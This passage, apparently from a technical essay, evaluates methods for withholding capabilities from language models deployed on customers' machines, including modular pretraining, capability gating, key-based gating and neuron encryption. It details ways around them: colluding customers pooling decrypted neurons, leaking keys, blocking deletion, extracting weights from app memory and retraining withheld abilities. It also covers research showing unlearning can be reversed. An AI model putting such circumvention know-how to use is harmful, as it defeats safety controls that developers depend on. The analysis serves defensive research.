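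He et al. argue that filters scale badly because a company would need a new classifier for each combination of features. This seems too pessimistic, since a company could train one classifier per feature and run only those that apply to a given customer, as Locket does with its adapters.

An adapter or module can instead contain the ability, so that the model lacks the ability without it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module for each sensitive subject to every MLP layer. When the training text is about virology, each update changes the virology module but only sometimes changes the shared part of the model. Most virology-specific knowledge therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can switch off.

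One test of modules that can be switched on separately used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The model performed about as well as five separate models trained without the withheld subjects, and took a fifth of the training compute. Combining several ordinary adapters made them perform worse, but switching on several modules together did not. This would matter to a hospital that bought a diagnosis module and later added one for maths.

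The modules also helped when the developer had labelled only half of the training text by subject. With a module switched off, the model predicted text on the withheld subjects about as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. A model trained without the labelled text on those subjects did about as well as an ordinary model after 85% of its training, because it had learned from the unlabelled half. Roland and colleagues have not tested the method on models with more than 5 billion parameters or after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. They also acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap heavily.

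This approach does not strictly need a TEE, since the developer can keep the coding module off the hospital's machine. A TEE becomes useful when some of the hospital's staff are allowed to use the module, so the machine has to hold it.

### Capability-Gated Language Models

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so a developer may prefer to add controls to one it already has. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, do this with a method from Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*. The method rewrites a weight matrix W as a series of simple pieces and keeps only the first r of them:

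W(r) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ

Each *a* is a row of numbers and each *b* is a column. Suppose a matrix has two pieces, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and columns (2, 1) and (0, 1). For the input (3, 1), the first row gives 3 + 1 = 4, so the first piece contributes 4 × (2, 1) = (8, 4). The second row gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the second piece contributes 2 × (0, 1) = (0, 2). The full output is (8, 6), and the level 1 output is (8, 4).

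Cutting pieces from a finished model would normally wreck it. Rauba and colleagues therefore train the model further, using both the full model and a randomly chosen lower level at every step, so that it learns to work at both. They lower levels across the whole model. Vanagas and colleagues also lower the levels of one to three matrices independently, because a restriction on a single subject should change only a few parts of the model.

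The main test model was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers with three MLP matrices each. This gives 84 control points with ten levels each, or 10^84 possible settings. The software estimates which control points matter most for a subject, measures the effect of lowering their levels, and searches for good combinations. The whole process took about 45 GPU-hours.

The settings form a lattice, which means any two of them can be combined into a setting below both, called the meet, and a setting above both, called the join. With three control points, a biology restriction might be (10, 4, 10) and a chemistry restriction (6, 10, 10). A customer under both restrictions gets the meet, (6, 4, 10), which takes the lower level at each point. The join takes the higher level at each point, which here gives (10, 10, 10), the unrestricted model.

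Vanagas and colleagues use the join to judge what customers could do by pooling their answers. If two customers were both barred from biology, but by restrictions at different control points, the join would be the full model, so a developer could not assume that the restrictions hold when the two work together. Their proof shows only that the pair can do at least as well as its better member on each subject, since either can pass a question to the other. The pair may not be able to do everything the join can, so testing the join looks more like a precaution than an exact measure of what colluding customers can do.

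### How much the settings removed

The tests used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Vanagas and colleagues split the questions in half before starting, used one half for the search, and looked at the results on the other half only once, at the end. They also tested the model on college-level science, which it should retain, and aimed to limit any rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) to 10%.

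The table shows the accuracy lost on the held-out half, in percentage points. The figures in brackets are for the half used in the search.

| Restriction aimed at | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | College science | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 (7.5) | 4.5 (6.7) | 0.2 (0.4) | 1.7 (−2.9) | 9% |
| Chemistry | 3.9 (5.2) | 5.3 (16.0) | 0.9 (−0.1) | 2.3 (−1.7) | 10% |
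| Cybersecurity | 3.8 (1.6) | 4.9 (7.4) | −1.0 (3.4) | 0.6 (−2.3) | 12% |
| All three | 6.1 (8.6) | 9.0 (6.1) | 0.3 (2.3) | 4.1 (6.4) | 37% |

Suppression on the target subject halved for biology, fell by two-thirds for chemistry and reversed for cybersecurity. The search had partly found settings that happened to suit the questions it used. Anyone who tests a restriction on the questions used to design it could make this mistake. Vanagas and colleagues deserve credit for reporting it plainly.

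Even the surviving effects are small. The full model answered about 65% of the held-out biology questions correctly, and the restricted one still answered about 61%, where guessing would give 25%. By the paper's definition, a restriction separates a user from a subject only when it brings accuracy close to guessing, and none of the three restrictions does. They were also not very selective, since the one aimed at cybersecurity reduced biology accuracy as much as the one aimed at biology.

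The weak result for cybersecurity is discouraging for a developer that wants to withhold coding. Vanagas and colleagues found no way to restrict cybersecurity without exceeding their limit on perplexity. Lowering a single control point affected cybersecurity only 36% as much as it affected biology and chemistry on average, partly because the model knew less about cybersecurity to begin with. When they compared only questions that the full model had answered correctly, cybersecurity was about as easy to suppress as biology, and chemistry was unusually easy.

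They also tested whether the settings removed knowledge or merely hid it. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's internal values. If the model's answers get worse but the probe's stay accurate, the restriction is working as a filter. They compared this gap between probe and model with the gap produced by an artificial filter, which left the model unchanged and shuffled its answer letters afterwards. The settings' gap was 13% of the filter's for biology, 7% for chemistry and slightly negative for cybersecurity. The settings therefore seem to have removed the little knowledge they suppressed. A more powerful probe might still find some of it, and the chemistry probe was too weak to support a firm conclusion.

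### Restrictions that do damage together

A hospital licensed only for diagnosis would need many restrictions at once. Vanagas and colleagues found that adding a second or third restriction usually preserved or strengthened the suppression from the first. On the held-out questions, no combination weakened that suppression by more than 2.4 points, and none of the decreases was statistically significant. Their proof that combined restrictions remain secure assumes that lowering a level never improves accuracy. This assumption is false in general, since accuracy improved in 383 of 2,016 measurements on single control points, but it held approximately for the combinations they tested.

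Useful abilities fared worse. Suppose the model prefers the right answer to a history question by a margin of 1.0, and each of two restrictions reduces that margin by 0.6. With one restriction the margin is 0.4 and the model still answers correctly, but with both it is −0.2 and the model answers incorrectly. If every history question were like this, two restrictions that each left accuracy at 100% would together reduce it to zero. A developer therefore cannot use separate tests of each restriction to put a limit on their combined damage.

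Something similar happened in SmolLM2-1.7B, the other model tested. No single restriction changed its accuracy on philosophy, history, law and economics by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1. Searching for a combination as a whole can avoid some of this damage, but a developer would then have to search and test again for each set of permissions it sells.

### Where the query-access assumption comes from

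All these results depend on the assumption that users have only query access, and Vanagas and colleagues state that the restrictions do not survive further training of the weights. On an ordinary server, the hospital could remove the restrictions without any training by setting all 84 control points back to ten. El Feghali and colleagues likewise argue that the underlying method offers no protection once the weights are public.

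A TEE is one way to limit the hospital to query access on its own machine, as long as nobody breaks the hardware's protection. The weights, the settings and the code that applies them must all be inside the TEE. The developer could also encrypt the withheld pieces of each matrix, much as SecNeuron encrypts neurons, so that someone who broke into the TEE could not immediately restore them. Nobody seems to have tried this combination.

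*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) describes another method that depends on a secret the user cannot reach. K-OTG scrambles the model's internal values just before the output layer, which turns them into a choice of word. It reorders the values, flips some of their signs and applies a few reflections. For example, reordering might turn (3, 1, −2) into (−2, 3, 1), and two sign flips would then give (2, 3, −1). The output layer works only with the original arrangement, so the scrambled values produce nonsense. With the right key, the software reverses the scrambling. The software derives a new arrangement for each request from the secret, which is stored on the server.

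Khan trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B with separate keys for general questions, coding and maths. On the Llama model, the right key unlocked a task 93–96% of the time and a wrong one 3–8% of the time. Each of the main quality tests used only 20 examples. The method slowed the models by about 40%, which Khan attributes to unoptimised Python code.

K-OTG leaves the model's ability to code intact. In normal use, the software returns a blocked message to any request without the right key, so the request never reaches the scrambling step. Khan assumes that nobody can remove the scrambling code, that a trusted service handles the keys and that the server's secret stays secret. On an ordinary machine, the hospital's administrator could violate all three assumptions. A TEE could make them hold, but a plain permission check inside the same TEE would be just as hard to remove and would avoid K-OTG's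 40% slowdown.

### What query access still allows

Someone at the hospital who can only send prompts might still try to get code by presenting the request as a puzzle, asking for the program one harmless-looking function at a time, or repeating the request until the model complies. Rauba and colleagues point out that repeated sampling can still reach an ability behind an output filter, and they accept that clever prompting may also recover abilities that their own method suppresses. If 5% of attempts succeed, as in Locket's worst case, a thousand attempts produce about 50 answers.

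A developer with its own data centre can watch for this kind of probing and suspend the account. Prompts at the hospital contain patient records, so the hospital may not let the developer read them. The policy code would then have to detect the probing. It could limit the number of refused requests, but the hospital can restart the virtual machine whenever it likes, so the count has to survive a restart. The developer's key service could store the count, but the virtual machine would then need a network connection.

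Users can also train another model to imitate the answers they receive. Khan doesn't claim that K-OTG resists this when the user has a valid key, and suggests request limits, watermarks and terms of use instead. The hospital could copy much of the diagnosis ability this way and keep the resulting weights outside the TEE. To copy the coding ability, it would need examples of code from the model. Any code that gets past a filter would be of full quality, but code from a model running without its coding module would be much less useful for training.

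## What an authorised user can do once the weights are decrypted

A hospital that runs SecNeuron on an ordinary server already has the weights of every neuron it is authorised to use. It therefore does not need to copy the model by imitating its answers, which is a slow and imperfect method.

Once SecNeuron's software has decrypted those neurons, using them no longer requires a key. The hospital can load a copy of its model on another machine, give one to a clinic that has no licence, or keep using the model after its own licence ends. Wang and colleagues assume in their threat model that the deployer has full access to the running model, and they leave the theft of decrypted weights to other defences.

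The hospital could also pass on keys, which are much smaller than weights. Each customer's secret key is personal, but the group keys it unlocks are the same for everyone. With five tasks, up to 16 groups involve diagnosis, and the common group brings the total to 17. At 16 bytes per key, these keys take up at most 272 bytes. If the hospital posted them online, anyone with the encrypted file could use the diagnosis capability. CP-ABE stops customers from combining their attributes, but it doesn't prevent this leak, because one customer's keys are enough.

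The developer would also struggle to find out who was responsible for a leak. If a customer's personal key appeared online, the developer could look it up in its records, but a group key could have come from any customer with access to that group. A watermark (a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a model's owner) would not identify the leaker, because all customers download the same file. Watermarks are also fragile, and Huang and colleagues say that a thief can disrupt the evidence by converting the model to another format. THEMIS, their watermarking tool for models on phones, succeeded over 80% of the time but could lower accuracy by as much as 12.76%.

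A withheld capability therefore stays secure only if every customer who has it protects the keys. Suppose 200 software firms hold the keys for coding, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. After a leak, the hospital could decrypt the coding neurons it downloaded with the model.

### Which neurons two customers can open together

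Customers can also pool what they have decrypted. With three tasks, such as diagnosis, coding and maths, SecNeuron sorts the neurons into up to eight groups, and anyone authorised for at least one of a group's tasks can decrypt that group.

| Neurons selected for | Customer with A | Customer with C | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | open | closed | open |
| B only | closed | closed | **closed** |
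| C only | closed | open | open |
| A and B | open | closed | open |
| A and C | open | open | open |
| B and C | closed | open | open |
| A, B and C | open | open | open |
| no task (common) | open | open | open |

Each customer can open five groups, and together they can open seven. They have every neuron that coding shares with another task and lack only the ones exclusive to coding. In general, if there are n tasks and the colluding customers hold permissions for k of them, the number of groups that stay closed is at most

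2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1

One customer with one of five tasks faces up to 15 closed groups. A coalition with four of the five faces just one.

SecNeuron's collusion theorem covers customers who pool their neurons, provided that coding fails without its exclusive neurons. Wang and colleagues did not test colluding customers, but their accuracy figures allow a check, because two colluding customers get exactly what one customer with both sets of permissions would get. The five-task test included several such combined sets.

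The full Gemma-2-27B model had 82.0% accuracy on code. Accuracy was 36.7% with permission for maths and stories only, and 50.8% when permission for email was added. A customer licensed for maths and stories could therefore gain 14 percentage points on code by teaming up with one licensed for email, although neither has permission for code. OPT-6.7B did not show this effect in the closest comparison available, where accuracy on code stayed at about 25% whether or not a customer with permission for health and maths also had permission for stories.

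A model with a next-token accuracy of 50.8% may still be unable to write a working program. Wang and colleagues report that a model with accuracy a little above 35% could not produce meaningful code, but they report no such test at 50.8%. The rise is also consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that accuracy stays below a limit the developer has set. It does suggest that the developer should test that limit for each withheld task with all the other tasks allowed, because the largest coalition without access to that task would have access to all the others.

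### When customers have every permission between them

If a software firm with permission for B joins the other two, it can decrypt the group exclusive to coding, so the three customers together have all eight groups. They can then put the neurons back in their original places and recover the full model with no loss of accuracy.

Wang and colleagues do not intend SecNeuron to prevent this, or the simpler case of two customers sharing one ability each, because they attribute it to weaknesses in the access policy.

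The exclusion is partly fair. No encryption can stop a software firm from writing a program and emailing it to the hospital. But with the coding neurons, the hospital can write as many programs as it likes, offline, without the firm seeing its requests. Sharing would also undermine one use that Wang and colleagues propose for SecNeuron, licensing each domain separately. Five companies that each wanted all five tasks would normally need 25 licences, but if they were willing to cheat, they could buy one task each and share.

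A stricter access policy would help only by keeping permissions away from people who might pool them. For example, the developer could refuse to license coding to any company that works closely with the hospital. Encrypting a separate file for each customer under different keys would not solve the problem. The software firm's keys would be useless on the hospital's file, but the neurons it decrypted would still work in the hospital's model, because both files contain the same weights.

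A single customer can get the same result by licensing the tasks one after another. Suppose the hospital licenses diagnosis for one year, maths for the next and coding for the third, giving up the old licence each time, so that the developer never authorises more than one task at once. If the hospital keeps what it decrypts, it has five groups after the first year, seven after the second and all eight after the third. It doesn't need to store the decrypted weights if it keeps each year's secret key, because the key still works on the published file.

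### Taking a capability back

Wang and colleagues suggest that SecNeuron could support a child mode on a phone or other smart device. When a child picks up the device, a short exchange of keys would disable social content, and another would re-enable it. Neither change would require a new download.

Enabling social content is simple. The device receives a secret key that covers it, opens the relevant groups and decrypts them. Disabling it takes more steps:

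1. The device stops the running model and erases the social-content neurons from memory and storage.
2. It erases the group keys for those neurons.
3. It erases the old secret key, which could otherwise unlock the group keys again.
4. It loads a secret key without permission for social content and restarts the model.

Only the last step involves sending a key. The others are deletions, and the developer cannot remotely confirm that an ordinary device has carried them out. A device that kept the old key could report success and later switch social content back on.

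Child mode could still work well because the child does not control the device. A parent sets it up, and the operating system prevents the child from reading the model's files or stopping the deletion. The old key could stay in protected storage that only the parent's passcode unlocks. The hospital, by contrast, has administrator access to its own server, so it controls the software that is supposed to delete the keys. If the developer wants to withdraw coding and the hospital would rather keep it, the hospital could stop the deletion.

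The developer can change the rules on the encrypted group keys, which take up only 8.9 KB for OPT-6.7B with five tasks. This keeps out new customers but doesn't affect anyone who has already opened the groups. The developer can also encrypt the affected neurons again under new keys, which would mean sending about 0.5 GB for one task. But the hospital would still have the old file and the old keys, and the old file would contain the same weights as the new one.

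If the developer releases an improved model every few months and encrypts each version under new keys, a customer that loses its licence can keep using only the last version it could decrypt. This may be enough protection for a company that sells access to the best available model. It helps much less if the developer withdrew access to the coding capability because someone used it to write ransomware, since last year's model could probably write ransomware too.

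A TEE runs the deletion in software that the hospital cannot alter. If the keys go straight into the TEE, a hospital that licensed a different task each year for three years would have only the current one, because it could not have saved the others.

However, if the TEE saves its keys to disk in encrypted form, the hospital can keep a copy of the disk from the year when it had access to coding and restore it later to regain that capability. The TEE can avoid this by fetching its keys from the developer at every start, which requires a network connection. For offline use, the keys need an expiry date and the TEE needs a clock that the hospital cannot turn back.

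Even a working TEE doesn't stop customers from helping each other. The software firm can type the hospital's coding requests into its own TEE and send back the answers. But it has to do this for every request, and the help stops when the developer withdraws the firm's permission.

### What happened to encrypted models in phone apps

A developer without a TEE might try to hide the decrypted model from the machine's owner by shipping SecNeuron's decryption software as a closed program that never saves the weights to disk and is hard to reverse-engineer. Phone app developers have tried this for years with smaller models.

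*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores. It found 1,468 apps with machine-learning models on the device, of which 602 (41%) stored the models without encryption. The study was presented at USENIX Security in 2021, so it describes an earlier generation of apps.

Sun and colleagues then tried to steal the encrypted models. Their tool inserted code into a running app and copied large blocks of memory just before the app released them. This worked because apps usually don't wipe the memory when they finish with a model. They got the machine-learning features running in 29 apps and recovered decrypted models from 18 of them, or 62% (the paper prints 66%). Because many apps used the same purchased models, the theft affected 347 apps.

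Extra layers of encryption did not help. One loan app encrypted each model file, packed the files into an archive and then encrypted the archive. The tool still found the decrypted models, because the app had to undo every layer before it could use them. The attack failed on 11 apps, but Sun and colleagues had deliberately kept it simple and attributed these failures to the tool's limits.

The study also shows how licences that work offline can be shared. Face++, a Chinese supplier of face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence, which gave it no control over how many devices used the model. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps contained the same licence, including one licence that 12 companies were using. They could not prove that this sharing was illegal, but it closely resembles what SecNeuron's customers could do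 with group keys.

Attackers' tools have improved since then. In *DEMISTIFY*, Ren and colleagues automated much of the work by combining analysis of an app's code with monitoring of the running app, and they concluded that developers' protections were still insufficient. In a 2026 survey of the field, Huang and colleagues found the same weakness. No matter how a developer disguises a model, the app has to reassemble a working version to get an answer, and someone who controls the phone can watch it do so.

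Disguising a model makes theft harder. Huang and colleagues say that custom encryption and unusual software "substantially complicate" extraction. DynaMO mixes up the model's operations so that the right values appear only when certain pairs run together. This reduced the share of weights that an attack could extract, from 98.76% to 52.52%, and increased memory use by 28.1%. MMGuard ties a model to one app, so that a stolen copy gives poor results anywhere else. But it runs this check on the user's phone, where the user can modify the check.

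Sun and colleagues contacted companies about their exposed models, and one company was waiting for hardware that could protect them. Huang and colleagues report that phones still have no widely adopted software for running models in a TEE, because a solution has to work with many model formats, chips and programming tools.

A closed program might deter an ordinary hospital, which has little reason to search its server's memory. It would do little against a determined attacker with administrator access and no deadline. An attack on a SecNeuron deployment also justifies more effort than one on a phone app, because a single success yields a large language model's weights.

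### Running a model that stays encrypted

All these problems arise because the hospital's computer decrypts the weights before using them. Two branches of cryptography let computers calculate with numbers that remain hidden.

Homomorphic encryption keeps the result of each addition or multiplication encrypted, so only someone with the key can read it. The version that most language-model systems use, called CKKS, packs thousands of numbers into each ciphertext and works on them all at once. A ciphertext can go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before it needs a slow operation called bootstrapping, which makes more possible. The model also contains functions that are not made of additions and multiplications, such as the one that turns attention scores into proportions, so the software has to approximate them using only those two operations.

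Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number between several computers, so that none of them can read it alone. Suppose two computers share a secret weight of 5 and keep only the last two digits of every result. One holds 83 and the other holds 22, which add up to 105, or 05. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, each computer multiplies its own share by 3. The first gets 249, which it keeps as 49, and the second gets 66. These add up to 115, or 15, which is the right answer. Addition works the same way. But when both numbers in a multiplication are secret, the computers have to exchange messages, and a language model needs a great many such multiplications.

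Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation are both much faster than they were a few years ago, but still very slow. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) used homomorphic encryption to generate text with Llama-3-8B. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, and You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, measured how long the same model takes to process an encrypted 128-token prompt before it starts to answer. For multi-party computation, *From Models to Services* (2026) gives a figure for PUMA, which divides the work among three parties.

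| Source | What it measured | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Models to Services* | generating one token, 7-billion-parameter model | three parties | about 5 minutes |
| Yu and colleagues | generating one token, Llama-3-8B | GPU | under 100 s |
| Fan and colleagues | reading 128 tokens, Llama-3-8B | one H100 | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues | reading 128 tokens, Llama-3-8B | one H100 | 94.5 s |
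| You and colleagues | reading 128 tokens, Llama-3-8B | eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| You and colleagues | reading 128 tokens, Llama-3-8B | eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |

At 100 seconds per token, an answer of 200 tokens would take more than five and a half hours. A TEE is much faster because the model inside it works on plaintext. Biderman, Narayan and Ré measured an added delay of less than 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model with long prompts on an H100 in confidential mode (*Mind the Trust Gap*).

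Larger models are even harder to run under cryptographic protection. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems and found that the largest model anyone had run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters. They project that a model with 70 billion parameters would take minutes to hours per token. They warn against comparing published speeds too closely, since only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable.

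The homomorphic systems in the table also solve the opposite problem, which is hiding a customer's prompt from the company running the model. The company's server has the weights in plaintext, and Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights. In the hospital case, the weights would have to be encrypted and the hospital's computer would do the work, which should be even slower. When the weights are in plaintext, most multiplications involve one encrypted number and one ordinary number. Encrypting the weights would make every multiplication after the first layer involve two encrypted numbers, which takes more computation. The encrypted weights would also take up far more memory.

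Faster chips and better algorithms may reduce these overheads, but they will not remove the need for a key. Computing with encrypted weights produces an encrypted answer. The hospital cannot hold the key to decrypt it, because that key would also decrypt the weights, so it has to send each answer to the developer or another keyholder. With multi-party computation, the developer has to keep a share of the weights and take part throughout. If all the shares were on computers the hospital controls, it could add them up and recover the weights.

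Either way, the hospital can no longer use the model independently and offline. It would have to do an enormous amount of computing and would still lose the service whenever the developer's server stopped. But the developer could count the answers and cut the hospital off at any time, and the hospital would never have usable weights to pool with anyone.

Decrypting answers for a customer that may be dishonest is also risky. The hospital won't want the developer to read its patients' diagnoses, so it could add a secret random number to each encrypted answer and subtract it after decryption. If the answer is 15 and the random number is 40, the developer sees only 55. But the hospital could disguise an encrypted weight in the same way and send that instead, and the developer would decrypt it without knowing it was a weight. By repeating this, the hospital could get the whole model, one batch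 of weights at a time.

To prevent this, the hospital would have to prove that each ciphertext really came from running the model. Such proofs exist for ordinary, unencrypted inference, but they are slow too. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's FlashProve, which takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove a single token from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, and about 21 seconds to check the proof. Many multi-party systems avoid the issue by assuming that everyone follows the protocol. A developer that distrusts the hospital would need protection against participants who cheat, which Das and colleagues note adds substantial overhead.

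In theory, program obfuscation could remove the need for a separate key holder by hiding the key inside a program that anyone can run but nobody can understand. No known method is close to fast enough for a language model, and the hospital could still copy the program and give it away.

The key holder could instead be a small trusted device in the hospital's own server room. Merbaum and colleagues describe such a system, MOSAIC, in which a trusted GPU, for example one running in a TEE, sends most of the arithmetic to untrusted GPUs without revealing the prompt or the model. Like the partition schemes, it disguises what it sends, but it bases the disguise on two problems that cryptographers believe are hard, one of which is Learning with Errors. On a model with 72 billion parameters, the trusted side spent 43 milliseconds on each token. That is fast enough for conversation, and the system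 would work offline as long as the hospital could not get into the trusted GPU. But MOSAIC does not check the untrusted GPUs' results, so the hospital could tamper with the calculation.

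## Whether a withheld capability is gone or can be trained back

Suppose the hospital shares nothing with other customers and never gets the coding keys. It runs SecNeuron's restricted model on its own server, without the coding neurons. When the developer calls coding "withheld", it could be making any of these claims:

- The hospital cannot decrypt the coding neurons.
- Without those neurons, the hospital's model is bad at coding.
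- The hospital cannot train its model to code well again, at least not more cheaply than it could get a good coding model elsewhere.

Encryption supports only the claim that the hospital can't decrypt the removed neurons without the key. The remaining model's coding ability depends on which neurons SecNeuron removed. The difficulty of retraining it to code depends on what the other neurons still contain and what training text the hospital can find.

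Anyone can download an open-weight model that writes code, so withholding this ability is useful only to the extent that the developer's model is better at it. A fair test of whether the ability can be trained back would train the restricted model and a similar model that never had the ability on the same text, and check whether the restricted one learns faster.

### Accuracy on withheld tasks

The abstract of the SecNeuron paper gives accuracy on unauthorised tasks as below 25%, but Wang and colleagues mostly measured higher accuracy in the test with five tasks. The ranges in the table cover runs that withheld different combinations of other tasks.

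| Task | OPT-6.7B, full model | OPT-6.7B, task withheld | Gemma-2-27B, full model | Gemma-2-27B, task withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 47.2% | 25.7% | 54.0% | 21.6–28.5% |
| Email | 60.7% | 28.0–28.9% | 63.0% | 29.4% |
| Code | 71.7% | 24.8–25.0% | 82.0% | 36.7–50.8% |
| Maths | 65.8% | not tested | 86.4% | 47.0% |
| Stories | 55.9% | 21.9–23.5% | 60.1% | not tested |

Only four of the fifteen measurements on withheld tasks are below 25%. OPT-6.7B comes close to that limit on every task, and its accuracy on code falls by almost two-thirds. Gemma-2-27B keeps much more accuracy, with 47.0% on maths and 50.8% on code when health is the only other withheld task. Its accuracy on code drops to 36.7% only when the developer also withholds email, so part of that drop comes from neurons SecNeuron selected for email. Wang and colleagues found that models with more neurons generally gave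 better results, but code seems to be an exception.

Gemma's 50.8% on code is a fall of 38%, so it also fails to meet the looser criteria that Wang and colleagues give for their two-task tests (a fall of more than 40%, or accuracy below 25%). They used the same selection threshold for every task for convenience. A higher threshold for code would probably reduce the 50.8%, but also somewhat worsen performance on the other tasks.

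### What next-token accuracy measures

Testers normally measure next-token accuracy by showing the model the real text up to some point, recording its guess for the next token, and then revealing the real token before moving on. An early mistake therefore doesn't affect later predictions. But when a model writes its own program, it has to build on what it has already written, including any mistakes.

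Many tokens in a program, such as closing brackets, line breaks and repeated variable names, also follow simple patterns, so a model can predict them without being able to solve any programming problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can hardly fall to zero, because language models have a general ability to predict text. A fixed accuracy limit such as 25% therefore reflects a different level of ability for stories than for code.

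The measure can also make a model look worse than it is. If a programmer named a variable "price" and the model predicts "cost", that counts as an error, although a program using "cost" throughout would work just as well. The full Gemma model predicts 82% of code tokens correctly, which would give it about a one in 400 million chance of getting 100 tokens in a row right. Models of this kind can still write working programs of that length, because they don't have to reproduce one particular program.

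We therefore can't tell from a score of 50.8% whether a model can code. A better test would have the model write programs and then run them. The closest test in the SecNeuron paper is a ransomware prompt, to which the restricted Gemma gave a useless answer. That was only one prompt, and a different one might have got a more useful answer.

Microsoft researchers tested models that had supposedly forgotten certain facts. Standard tests suggested that the facts were gone, but the researchers recovered them by changing the questions and using strategic prompts (Hughes, 2026, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*). They succeeded in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). This is weak evidence about SecNeuron, which removes neurons, whereas unlearning only retrains them. Still, a developer checking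 a restricted model should try many kinds of prompt, including some that contain worked examples of the withheld task.

### Restoring an ability without the original neurons

Wang and colleagues write that recovering the ability to do other tasks "would also require an exhaustive search of 2^128 possibilities". This is true of recovering the original neurons, assuming 128-bit keys and sound encryption. But the hospital only needs a model that can code, and it could try to get one by training the neurons it already has.

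The paper doesn't report any attempt to train a withheld capability back. This is a serious omission because the deployer has full access to the decrypted weights and can retrain them. The theorems don't cover retraining, since they assume the weights are fixed.

The hospital would start with most of a model that used to code well. Withholding one task from OPT-6.7B removes about 8% of its weights. All the attention layers remain, along with every neuron that coding shares with an authorised task.

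The computing would not be expensive. Fine-tuning takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, so training 27 billion weights on a billion tokens of code takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations. A server with eight H100s, running at 40% of its rated speed, would need about 14 hours. How much of Gemma's coding ability this would restore is unknown. That is the most important number missing from the case for SecNeuron, and the developer could measure it before releasing a model.

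### What models still know after unlearning

The best evidence on relearning comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. Wang and colleagues decided against unlearning because they consider it irreversible. In their view, a developer that removed coding from the hospital's copy could not restore it if the hospital later paid for it. However, attackers seem able to reverse unlearning.

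*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an influential test that Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger published in October 2024. They gave an attacker some of the facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten, and the attacker fine-tuned the model on them. They then tested the model on other facts of the same kind that nobody could work out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

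This result is convincing because a model can't work out the date of one battle from the date of another. If training on half of the dates brings back the other half, the model must still have had them after unlearning, which had only stopped it from outputting them.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the internals of public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it.

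Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on the 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Testers usually have the model pick a letter from A to D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% this way, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers. 凤凰网 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

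The article describes two ways in which the knowledge was hidden:

- In some models, unlearning had created something like a trigger. When the model read text about cybersecurity, certain neurons disrupted the rest of its calculation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked like this.
- In others, the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers, and the model suppressed it near the end. Four methods had this effect. They made neurons that are active on all kinds of text respond 3 to 50 times more strongly, and one method, TAR, made them respond hundreds of times more strongly.

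The changes that bring back suppressed answers can be small. In several models with about 460,000 neurons each, Shone and Dunlap recovered some of these answers by returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state. With two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, they removed a single pattern that unlearning had added to the model's internal values, and the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

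These results fit Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning tends to put a thin wrapper over an ability. The results don't apply directly to SecNeuron, which adds no wrapper for the hospital to remove. The hospital also can't restore the coding neurons to their earlier state, because it has never had them in usable form. In this respect, SecNeuron's approach is better than unlearning.

But removing neurons may still leave much of the knowledge behind. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. If knowledge of a programming language is that spread out, the neurons that respond most strongly to code will contain only part of it. Another of Shone and Dunlap's case studies found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in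 pretraining, so the neurons left in the hospital's model may make it easier for the hospital to train the capability back.

El Feghali and colleagues ran an experiment that gives a rough idea of how a model recovers from damage to its structure. They swapped about 5% of the weights between layers in an ordinary model with 180 million parameters. Its loss on English text (a measure of prediction error) rose to more than 5.0, compared with about 3.1 for a tiered model of the same size. They then trained only the swapped weights, on two billion tokens of Spanish. This partly reversed the rise in English loss, but the loss never fell to the level of an undamaged model.

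Swapping weights is different from removing them, and it harms every task at once. An attacker who trained all the weights on text from the missing task should also do better than this.

### Passwords typed into the prompt

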